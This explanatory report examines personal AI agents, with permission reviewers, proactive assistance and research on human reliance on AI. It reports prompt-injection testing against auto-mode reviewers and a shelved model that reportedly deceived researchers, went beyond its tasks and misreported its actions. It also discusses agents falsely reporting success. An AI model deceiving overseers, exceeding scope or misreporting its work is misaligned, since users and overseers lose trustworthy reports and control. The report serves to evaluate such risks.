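| Ordinary actions that the reviewer stopped | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of real actions that needed review |
| Overeager actions that it let through | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Data theft or prompt injection that it let through | 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data thefts | 0.7% of artificial prompt injections |

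The tests differ too much to rank the products, and 52 cases give only a rough estimate. At the Claude Code rates, the agent in the example would carry out one harmful action every 147 days and have a harmless one wrongly blocked about once a week, while taking almost none of the user's time. A reviewer can be mistaken or deceived, and both companies say using one reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

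In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had faced. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. This comparison has the same weaknesses as the testers' results, but the gap is so large that more careful testers would probably have narrowed it without closing it.

Evidence from real work supports this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, programmers chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

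For prompt injection, the model may matter more than the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without a reviewer, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models at the time, so auto mode had little left to prevent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from review, which cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the protections that each company builds into its browser products. Both companies have since released newer models.

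Programmers who dislike auto mode can switch it off with a keystroke, but most consumers will probably keep the default. For them, a reviewer is likely to be better protection than dozens of prompts they don't read, but it can't take over every decision. A reviewer could confirm that Omar asked for a hotel in Lisbon and that the payment goes to a real hotel, and still miss that he would rather pay less and stay outside the centre. Meta's rule that Muse must ask before each purchase would therefore make sense even if Sentinel never made a mistake.

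## OpenAI's dots: acting before being asked

The permission checks in Muse and Claude Code begin after the agent has chosen a task. An agent that starts work on its own also has to judge whether its user would want that work. The main selling point of OpenAI's dots is proactivity, which means speaking up or acting without being asked at the time. In its December announcement, OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask".

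### What a dot does between requests

A new dot starts with information about its user from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. At first it can use only its own cloud computer. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees describes how a dot asked for access to other tools as tasks required them. With permission, a dot can also work on its owner's laptop. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that since December dots have been able to sign in to websites through a password manager.

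Users can give a dot a single task or a continuing responsibility. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, suggests having it watch for unpaid invoices or keep track of commitments. Unlike a scheduled job, such as OpenClaw's morning summary, a responsibility has no set time or task, so the dot has to work out when something deserves attention and what to do about it.

Dots also look for work that nobody has assigned, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". Riley (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that a dot's connections to the user's apps are read-only during this research, so it can find an overdue bill but can't pay it or write to the company. Text planted in an email could still influence what the dot proposes later.

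Any action that could affect an account or share information must pass an automatic review before a dot takes it. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop the dot. Users can add Custom Rules that block an action or require their approval, but they must always do some tasks themselves, such as changing a password, according to Keverenge. An activity view shows background work and lets the user redirect or stop it.

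A dot uses computing power to look for tasks, even when it finds none. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry called these abilities "compute-heavy" in November. At first, individual subscribers needed a $100-a-month plan. OpenAI then began sending some tasks to cheaper models, and in December it opened dots to its $20 plan. By OpenAI's own measurements, the newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Dots are for adults only, and each personal account gets one.

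### A refund for a television

In one of OpenAI's examples, the dot detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The details below are invented but follow the limits OpenAI describes.

Dana bought a television for $1,100 on 10 November and let her dot read her email. In early December the dot finds the receipt and sees that the shop now sells the television for $800. It compares the model numbers, since manufacturers often sell several nearly identical televisions. Then it reads the shop's price-drop policy, which covers drops within 30 days but excludes items from other sellers on the shop's website. The dot has only read things so far, and it has found that Dana's purchase qualifies until 10 December.

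It then drafts a request with the order number and both prices, and asks Dana whether to send it. She may know something that isn't in her email, such as that she returned the television on Saturday or wants to return it because the picture is poor. Its message to her should therefore say that the refund applies only if she is keeping the television. It should also give the deadline, because a request she approves on 11 December would be too late.

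If Dana approves, the dot submits the form and watches for a reply. If the shop refuses, the dot might suggest returning the television and buying it again at the lower price, which Dana would have to approve separately.

An ordinary chatbot could help with most of these steps, but Dana would have to think to ask, and few people keep checking the price of something they already own. The best argument for proactivity is that it can help with problems the user doesn't know about. But OpenAI's example doesn't show how often a dot finds such a refund or how many false leads it reports.

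### When to act, ask or stay silent

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a rule for such decisions in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He had built LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted help, or do nothing.

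Under Horvitz's rule, software should act if the expected value of acting is higher than the expected value of not acting. That depends on *p*, the probability that the user wants the action, and on how good or bad each of four outcomes would be. For example:

| | The user wants the action | The user doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| The software acts | 1 | 0 |
| The software does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

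The 0.4 reflects that a user who gets no help can still do the job without it. Acting has an expected value of 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is just *p*. Doing nothing has an expected value of 0.4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.6*p*. The software should act when

*p* > 1 − 0.6*p*, which means *p* > 0.625

If an unwanted action does real damage, so its value is −3 instead of 0, the expected value of acting falls to *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, and the threshold rises to 4/4.6, or about 0.87. In general, if *B* is what the user gains from a wanted action and *C* is what they lose from an unwanted one, the threshold is *C*/(*B* + *C*).

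Asking needs values of its own. Suppose a question is worth 0.9 when the user wants the action, because it causes a short delay, and 0.7 when they don't, because it interrupts them for nothing. The expected value of asking is then 0.7 + 0.2*p*, and the best choice depends on *p* as follows:

| Value of an unwanted action | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *p* below 0.375 | *p* from 0.375 to 0.875 | *p* above 0.875 |
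| −3 | *p* below 0.375 | *p* from 0.375 to about 0.97 | *p* above about 0.97 |

When the software can ask, it needs to be more confident before it acts, even if a mistake would do little harm. Dana's dot might estimate a 95% chance that she wants the refund. But a false claim on a television she has already returned would be embarrassing and might cause trouble with the shop, so the second row applies and the dot should ask.

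Looking up the shop's policy, by contrast, does Dana almost no harm if she turns out not to care, so *C* and the threshold are both close to zero. Even a small chance of finding something useful justifies looking. Dots' fixed limits have much the same effect as the rule, since they let a dot read freely but require a check before it changes anything.

The rule works well only if its numbers are accurate. Horvitz pointed out that they change with the situation, since an unwanted window, for example, is more annoying on a crowded screen. They also differ between people. One user may welcome a message about a $5 saving that another would find annoying. The company may also be tempted to treat unnecessary messages as harmless, because notifications bring people back to the app.

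### What went wrong with Clippy

Microsoft added an animated helper to Office 97, which most users knew as Clippy, the paperclip. If someone typed "Dear", Clippy appeared and offered to help them write a letter. Many people found it infuriating. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

Horvitz and colleagues had built a more careful prototype called Lumière, which estimated what a user needed from their recent actions and their skill with the program. Microsoft used simpler rules for Clippy's unprompted tips and kept no lasting profile of the user. Clippy could therefore offer the same help to someone who had written hundreds of letters.

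Horvitz's rule shows why that was a mistake. If one letter writer in ten wants help, *p* is 0.1, far below the 0.375 needed to justify a question. Clippy also failed to use the evidence from each refusal. Suppose the software knows nothing about a user and starts with *p* = 0.5, which justifies asking once. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to update the estimate, divides the number of acceptances plus one by the number of offers plus two. After one refusal, that gives 1/3, which is below 0.375, so the software should stop asking about letters.

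Today's models understand far more than the word "Dear", so they can estimate *p* much better. But a model that understands a letter perfectly can still interrupt too often if its designers underestimate how much an interruption disrupts people. In 2007 Shamsi Iqbal and Horvitz published a field study of 27 people's computer use over two weeks. After an alert made people switch tasks, they spent nearly ten minutes on the interruption and typically needed another ten to 15 minutes before they returned to focused work.

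### Experiments with proactive assistants

Much of the recent experimental evidence comes from studies of programmers. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues had 18 people try three versions of a programming assistant. One waited for requests, and the other two also offered help based on what the person was doing. The proactive versions made people more efficient but disrupted their work. The disruption was smaller when the assistant showed what it was doing and where in the code it was working. People also worried about losing control of their code and understanding less of it.

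Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar tradeoff in *Need Help?*, a randomised experiment. Programmers got more done with a proactive assistant than with an ordinary chatbot, but they liked it less when it made suggestions more often.

Timing seems to matter a great deal. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues followed 15 professional programmers for five days of normal work, during which an assistant stepped in 229 times. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came after they had saved a finished piece of work, but dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, such as just after they had rejected an edit. They also understood well-timed suggestions faster than suggestions they had asked for, in 45 seconds compared with 101.

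A personal agent could apply the same principle and hold a message about Dana's refund until she finishes a meeting. But a programming tool can detect the end of a task from a saved file, while a dot has to guess from a calendar whether someone is free. Programmers also expect suggestions about the code in front of them, but Dana may be surprised by a message about a television while she is cooking.

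A single session in a laboratory can make a proactive assistant look better than it would be at home. Researchers give participants a task that they are likely to need help with, whereas most moments in ordinary life call for no help at all. Suppose an agent detects 90% of the moments when its user wants help and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. The share of its messages that are welcome depends on how often help is needed:

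| Moments when the user wants help | Welcome messages |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in a laboratory task | 95% |
| 1 in 100, as on an ordinary day | 15% |

The same agent would seem excellent in the first setting and behave much like Clippy in the second. To justify even asking on an ordinary day, it would have to cut its false alarms from 5% to about 1.5%. Short studies also end before people get used to the messages and start ignoring them, or before an early wrong guess has led to several more. A five-day study of people's normal work is an improvement, but it would still miss a mistake that people discover only when next month's bill arrives.

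### Testing whether a model can keep quiet

A benchmark can test whether an agent stays silent when it should by including situations in which the right response is to do nothing. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes such situations. It gave models descriptions of a person's activity on a computer, and each model had to propose a task or stay silent. Another model, trained on people's judgments, predicted whether the user would accept the proposal.

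GPT-4o missed about 2% of the occasions when the user wanted help, but about 52% of its offers were unwanted. Qwen2-7B, a small model the researchers trained for this task, never missed an occasion, but about half of its offers were also unwanted.

The trained model nevertheless got the highest score, 66.5%, because the researchers ranked models by F1, which combines precision (the share of offers that were welcome) with recall (the share of needs that the model noticed):

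F1 = 2 × 0.498 × 1 / (0.498 + 1) = 0.665

A model can therefore do well on this measure while hardly ever staying silent, so designers who care about interruptions should look at unwanted offers separately. If half of an agent's guesses are correct, the values in the example above would justify asking but not acting. The share of correct guesses would be lower in daily life, where fewer moments call for help.

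Finding the right problem is also hard. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues gave models a person's documents, emails and calendar entries with a problem hidden in them. The models had to find the problem, identify its cause and choose the right action, much as a dot has to connect an old receipt with a new price. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did all three in 40% of cases.

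These companies have since released much more capable models, so the figures are out of date as a measure of ability. OpenAI's newer evaluation, LifeVal, covers tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, according to Forlini. Users would normally request such tasks, so doing them well doesn't show that a model will leave its user alone when it should.

### What early testers found

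Testers have described dots catching scheduling and billing problems. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) recounts that, during the rescheduling of a flight, the dot warned that the new time would clash with a meeting requested in a Slack message Shipper hadn't read. According to Riley, another early tester had forgotten to bill a publication. The dot noticed the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. In both cases the necessary information was already in the user's accounts, but the user hadn't connected it.

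Shipper nevertheless advised most people to wait a week or two, because the pre-launch version often had permission problems, dropped messages and failed to connect to the in-app browser. Shipper and the dot both got confused about whether the dot should work on its own computer, in that browser or in a separate chat. Voorhees, however, found the permission requests natural and well paced.

| Tester | What helped | What caused trouble |
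|---|---|---|
| Shipper | A warning about a clash, and sorting of incoming messages | Permissions, dropped messages, browser failures |
| Voorhees | Permission requests that came when a task needed them | One long chat that the user can't search |
| Ortiz | Observations that arrived without any instructions | None described |
| Hoeijmakers | Help with keeping track of unfinished business | Uncertainty about what the dot adds |

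Ortiz, a self-described sceptic, had rarely found a good use for an agent. After a quick setup and no further instructions, the dot began sending notifications that "honestly amazed" Ortiz. This suggests that proactivity can help people who don't know what to ask for. Hoeijmakers, by contrast, would "quite happily be left alone" when nothing needs attention.

These accounts show what can happen better than they show how often it happens. Testers remember a good catch but can't list the problems the dot missed, and none of the four counted unnecessary notifications. All four write about technology or use it heavily at work, so they have plenty of meetings, messages and invoices for a dot to find. Shipper tested the dot in September, and OpenAI may have fixed many of the faults since.

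A diary would give better evidence. Over a month, users could mark each message as welcome, unnecessary or badly timed, and then search their email for anything important that the dot had missed. The share of messages marked welcome would estimate *p*, and the search would show what users had lost when the dot didn't message them.

### Why the dot's reports have to be true

On 28 September, the day before it launched dots, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It had been expected to handle tasks without human help much better than GPT-6 Astra. But *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went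 beyond its assigned tasks.

Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Dots launched on the existing GPT-6 Astra instead, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. The decision shows that OpenAI takes such failures seriously enough to hold back a model, but GPT-6 Astra may still sometimes misreport its work, since Jain only compared the two.

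Truthful reports matter more when nobody asked for the work. If Dana had requested a refund herself, she would expect $300 and notice if it never came. If the dot starts the work, its message may be the only reason she knows about the refund at all. Her approval depends on the message too, because she is relying on the dot's account of the shop's policy. Several kinds of false report could harm her:

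| What the dot tells Dana | What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It sent the request | The form failed to submit | She misses the deadline and loses $300 |
| It checked the shop's policy | It guessed from another shop's policy | The shop refuses her claim |
| It only read her email | It also wrote to the shop | She doesn't know what the shop has heard in her name |
| Nothing | It lost access to her email | She thinks the dot is still watching |

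These reports can do damage even if the dot doesn't intend to deceive. Since dots learn from their users' feedback, a false report could also reinforce itself. If Dana thanks the dot for a request it never sent, it may learn that announcing success pleases her.

Records that don't depend on the model's own account can provide some protection. The software can attach the shop's confirmation number to the message, or a copy of the page that appeared after the dot submitted the form. If there is no confirmation, the software can label the request as unconfirmed, whatever the model has written. The read-only limit on proactive research also helps, because Dana doesn't have to rely on the dot's message to know that it changed nothing.

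The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with, because silence is also a kind of report. Suppose something in Dana's email needs attention in one week out of ten, and the dot catches 80% of these problems. If she hears nothing, the chance that she has missed something that week is

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If the dot has lost access to her email, or the app drops its messages as it did for Shipper, the chance is 10%, but the silence looks the same to her. Someone who has stopped checking their invoices because a dot watches them is worse off in those weeks than someone without a dot. A daily message confirming that all is well would solve this but add another interruption. The activity view could instead show when the dot last read her email, with a notification only if it has been locked out for more than a day.

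## The OpenAI and MIT trial: how continued use affects reliance

A habit such as leaving invoices to a dot forms over weeks, but most experiments with AI assistants last about an hour. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT use, loneliness and emotional dependence. Although participants talked to ChatGPT and didn't delegate errands to it, the trial still shows how hard it is to find out how continued use affects people.

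### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more expressive one) with three kinds of conversation (topics of the participant's choice, personal topics such as gratitude, or impersonal topics such as history).

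Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which roughly means excessive or compulsive use.

The assigned conditions made little difference. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice were somewhat less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier and less dependent than those who conversed freely. In a later revision, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

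Time spent was a much better predictor. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less and showed more problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, so this correlation doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. A breakup during the trial, for example, could make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to ChatGPT for longer. To test the effect of time, researchers would have to assign it, for example by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for 30.

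The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can show whether voice differs from text, but not whether four weeks of ChatGPT leave people better or worse off than four weeks without it. Two other experiments did include a comparison without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), talking to a chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's loneliness or relationships. In the experiment described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, texting a fellow first-year student reduced students' loneliness, but texting a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend did not.

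Averages can hide strong effects on a few people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs.

### How to measure reliance

Emotional dependence is different from overreliance. A person who lets an agent pay every bill may rely on it too much without feeling any attachment to it. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that researchers measure reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Both counts require knowing which advice was right.

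Companies can easily measure how often users agree with an agent, but that number alone says little. Suppose an agent sorts 100 emails into those that need a reply and those that don't, and gets 80 right. Three users each accept 80 of its labels:

| User | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Overall agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80% | 96 |
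| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Carla | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60 |

Ana catches nearly all the mistakes. Ben accepts four labels in five whether they are right or wrong, so his checking doesn't help. Carla changes only labels that are already right. Ben and Carla would both do better by accepting everything, which would give 80 correct decisions. A company that saw only the 80% acceptance rate could not tell the three users apart.

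Researchers can learn more by having people decide before they see the AI's advice. They can then measure the "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a fraction of the gap between the two estimates. If someone expects a flight to cost $300, sees the agent's estimate of $400 and settles on $375, the weight is 0.75.

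*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two further measures that separate good switches from bad ones. Suppose a user disagrees with the agent about 30 emails. The agent is right about 20 of them, and the user switches on 18. The user is right about the other ten and stands firm on eight. Then

relative AI reliance = 18 / (18 + 2) = 0.9

relative self-reliance = 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8

A perfect user would score 1 on both measures. They are hard to apply to a personal agent in daily use because the user normally sees the recommendation first and has no earlier answer to compare it with.

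### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how well people tell right advice from wrong. Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

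In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to a random selection of questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

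People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice left them worse off than no advice. Shaw and Nave express the gap between the last two figures as Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √0.710 − 2 arcsin √0.315 ≈ 0.81

By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although about half of its advice was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which appears even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy.

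Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a defined part of the work, such as a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

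The experiment shows how little protection a user's own review may provide when a mistake occurs. It doesn't show how often people are misled in practice, because these questions were chosen to mislead and today's models would rarely get them wrong unless told to. If people reviewed the 100 email labels with the same acceptance rates, they would accept 74 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. They would make about 78 correct decisions, slightly fewer than the 80 they would get by accepting every label without review.

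### Losing a skill, or never building it

People who accept wrong answers may also become less able to spot them over time. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning Trio, a library for the programming language Python that none of them knew. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for a year. Each had to complete two coding tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz.

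The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports an effect size of d = 0.738. By the conversion used earlier for goal tracking, a randomly chosen person who had worked without AI would have about a 70% chance of outscoring one who had used it. The group with the assistant finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

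The largest gap was in debugging, a skill people need to supervise a programming agent. Something similar could happen with household tasks. A person who has let an agent choose their insurance for five years may not know how much excess (the part of a claim the customer pays) is normal, and would then be unlikely to notice a bad one in an approval prompt.

People who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions tended to learn more than those who had it write everything. But they chose how to use it, so they may have been more interested in learning from the start. The Turkish classroom experiment described earlier is better evidence on whether the way people use an assistant affects their learning, because it randomly assigned students to a chatbot that gave hints or one that gave answers.

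*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI use to students spending less time on mathematics problems and learning less from them. It finds no comparable loss of knowledge from calculators, spreadsheets and search engines. It explains the difference in Shaw and Nave's terms, in that a student with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do. The decline varied with students' age and with supervision, so a teacher's presence may limit it.

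Experienced people can lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and the patients or the workload may have changed. Still, a drop of six percentage points within months is worrying in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

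### What makes people check

Money and feedback help people reject wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, which is still fewer than half, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones. For the 100 email labels, these rates would raise the number of correct decisions from about 74 to 82.

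Users of personal agents rarely get feedback that quickly. They may find out only on arrival that a hotel was a bad choice, and may never find out that another insurer was cheaper. An agent could provide some of this feedback by checking later whether its choices turned out well and reporting the bad ones, though the company that owns it may not want to disclose them.

Asking people to decide first is another remedy. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than an explanation alone did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped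 most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

With 20 suggestions a day, a 30-second wait for each would also add up to ten minutes, and people would probably tire of it as programmers tire of approval prompts. A company that judges its agent by satisfaction scores would be tempted to remove the wait for the users who need it.

People may tolerate checks better when they take less effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. People also checked more when they were paid more for accuracy. By this standard, a paragraph about why an agent recommended a hotel does little, because checking it takes as long as searching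 again. A link to the line in the hotel's policy that allows free cancellation is more useful because the user can check it in five seconds.

In a similar study of shopping research, Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues had people compare cars using a search tool based on a language model. The tool made them faster but misled them when it gave wrong figures. Colouring the doubtful figures helped people notice far more errors and left most other measures, such as speed, about the same. For an agent, colouring looks like the best trade-off among these remedies, provided the software can tell which facts are doubtful.

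### When people hand over judgment

Many decisions people bring to an assistant depend on what they care about, unlike puzzles and mazes, which have right answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The definition includes actions taken on the person's behalf, so it also covers agents.

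A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of risk on a four-level scale from none to severe. Another step grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats. In a validation test, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a person's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it treats "moderate" as close enough to "severe".

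Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. Personal agents deal with relationships and lifestyle much more than programming tools do.

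In the cases most relevant to agents, users handed over actions to Claude. They repeatedly asked what to say to a partner or parent, and Claude wrote complete messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Many users seem to have sent these word for word, and some later expressed regrets such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of this kind of harm in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million.

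These users still had to copy the message and press send. An agent with access to their accounts could do both, removing one of their last chances to change their minds. An approval prompt restores that chance if the user reads the message and considers whether it sounds like them.

To learn how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, but still above average when they had adopted a false belief. People can notice an action they regret more easily than a false belief, because the belief seems true to them.

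Companies use ratings like these to train models, so they could end up rewarding answers that take over people's judgment. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score a model's answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged them much. Stored memories may add to the problem because they can make a model agree with its user more.

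In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell why, because the models and the people who gave ratings both changed, and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal matters.

More seriously, transcripts don't show what a user values, or whether someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message has thought about it for a week or not at all. The analysis also treated each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who acted on the advice and never mentioned it again. The reported rates of actual harm are therefore probably too low, while the rates of risk include many people who came to no harm.

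### Does delegating make people freer?

Since well before AI, philosophers have disagreed about when handing over a decision reduces someone's autonomy. On one side, Robert Goodin and colleagues (2008), in *Discretionary Time*, treat the hours people have left after necessary work as a measure of their freedom. Someone who spends every Sunday evening on forms is free in principle to learn the guitar, but doesn't have the time. An agent that fills in the forms gives them a real choice.

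There is some evidence that people value saving time. Ashley Whillans and colleagues (2017) gave 60 working adults $40 to spend on something that would save them time and, on another weekend, $40 to spend on an object. They were happier after buying time than after buying the object. The finding is only about mood, but it suggests that people don't enjoy their chores.

Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) supports a broader version of this view. Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. People can exercise it by considering which decisions matter to them and delegating the rest, as when they choose a doctor and follow the doctor's advice. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that neither deferring to someone nor losing a skill is harmful in itself. For example, people who use satellite navigation can still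 go where they want, even though they have lost the ability to steer by the stars.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that judgment and moral feeling, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". He thought that someone who lets others choose their plan of life needs no ability beyond imitation. On this view, even an agent that always chose correctly would deprive its user of practice in judging. People also discover what they value partly by choosing. Someone who visits three flats may realise that they care more about light than about space. An agent that knew only their stated preference for space would have booked the larger, darker flat, and they might never have learned that light mattered more to them.

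Both sides can welcome an agent that renews a parking permit. They disagree about a person who, after thinking it over, happily lets an agent decide which friends to see each week and has a good social life as a result. For Dworkin, this person can still be autonomous if they keep reflecting on the arrangement and could end it. For Mill, they have stopped doing something people need to do for themselves, however well it turns out. No experiment can settle this, because the disagreement is about what autonomy is.

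The case for delegation assumes that people remain able to review what they have delegated, and experiments bear on that assumption. Shaw and Nave's participants felt more confident when they used a chatbot, even though it was wrong half the time. If agents have the same effect, people may endorse an arrangement because they no longer see its faults. The studies of skill suggest that people may also become less able to judge an agent's work. So delegation probably does the most harm when a choice expresses or shapes what a person values and they have stopped reviewing it.

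A task can be both a chore and a choice. A weekly grocery order is a chore, but it includes a small moral decision between cheap eggs and free-range ones. An agent could ask about the eggs once, remember the answer, and ask again after a year or whenever the price difference changes a lot. The user would still make the decision and save most of the time the order takes.

### Agents that act for months

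Results from chatbots apply to some parts of a personal agent better than others. Shaw and Nave's experiments apply most directly when an agent recommends something and asks for approval, since the user again has to decide whether to trust a fluent answer. The OpenAI and MIT trial applies less directly because its best predictor was time spent talking, and someone who delegates 40 tasks a day to an agent may talk to it for only two minutes. Many of an agent's mistakes would also go unseen by the user and be missing from a transcript of the conversation.

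By early December 2026, Muse and dots had been available for less than three months, so no study could have followed their users for longer. The longest records described so far come from other kinds of product. Anthropic's data on Claude Code covers programmers with hundreds of sessions, and the year-long diabetes trial tested an app that only coached people. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, call for studies that follow people in everyday life and measure how repeated interventions affect their trust, learning, reliance and well-being.

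Usage data alone would not be enough. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that it comes mostly from people who already have the relevant skills, and that it shows how they perform but not what they are learning. Controlled studies measure learning, but mostly among students and beginners, and they don't show what happens over years of ordinary use.

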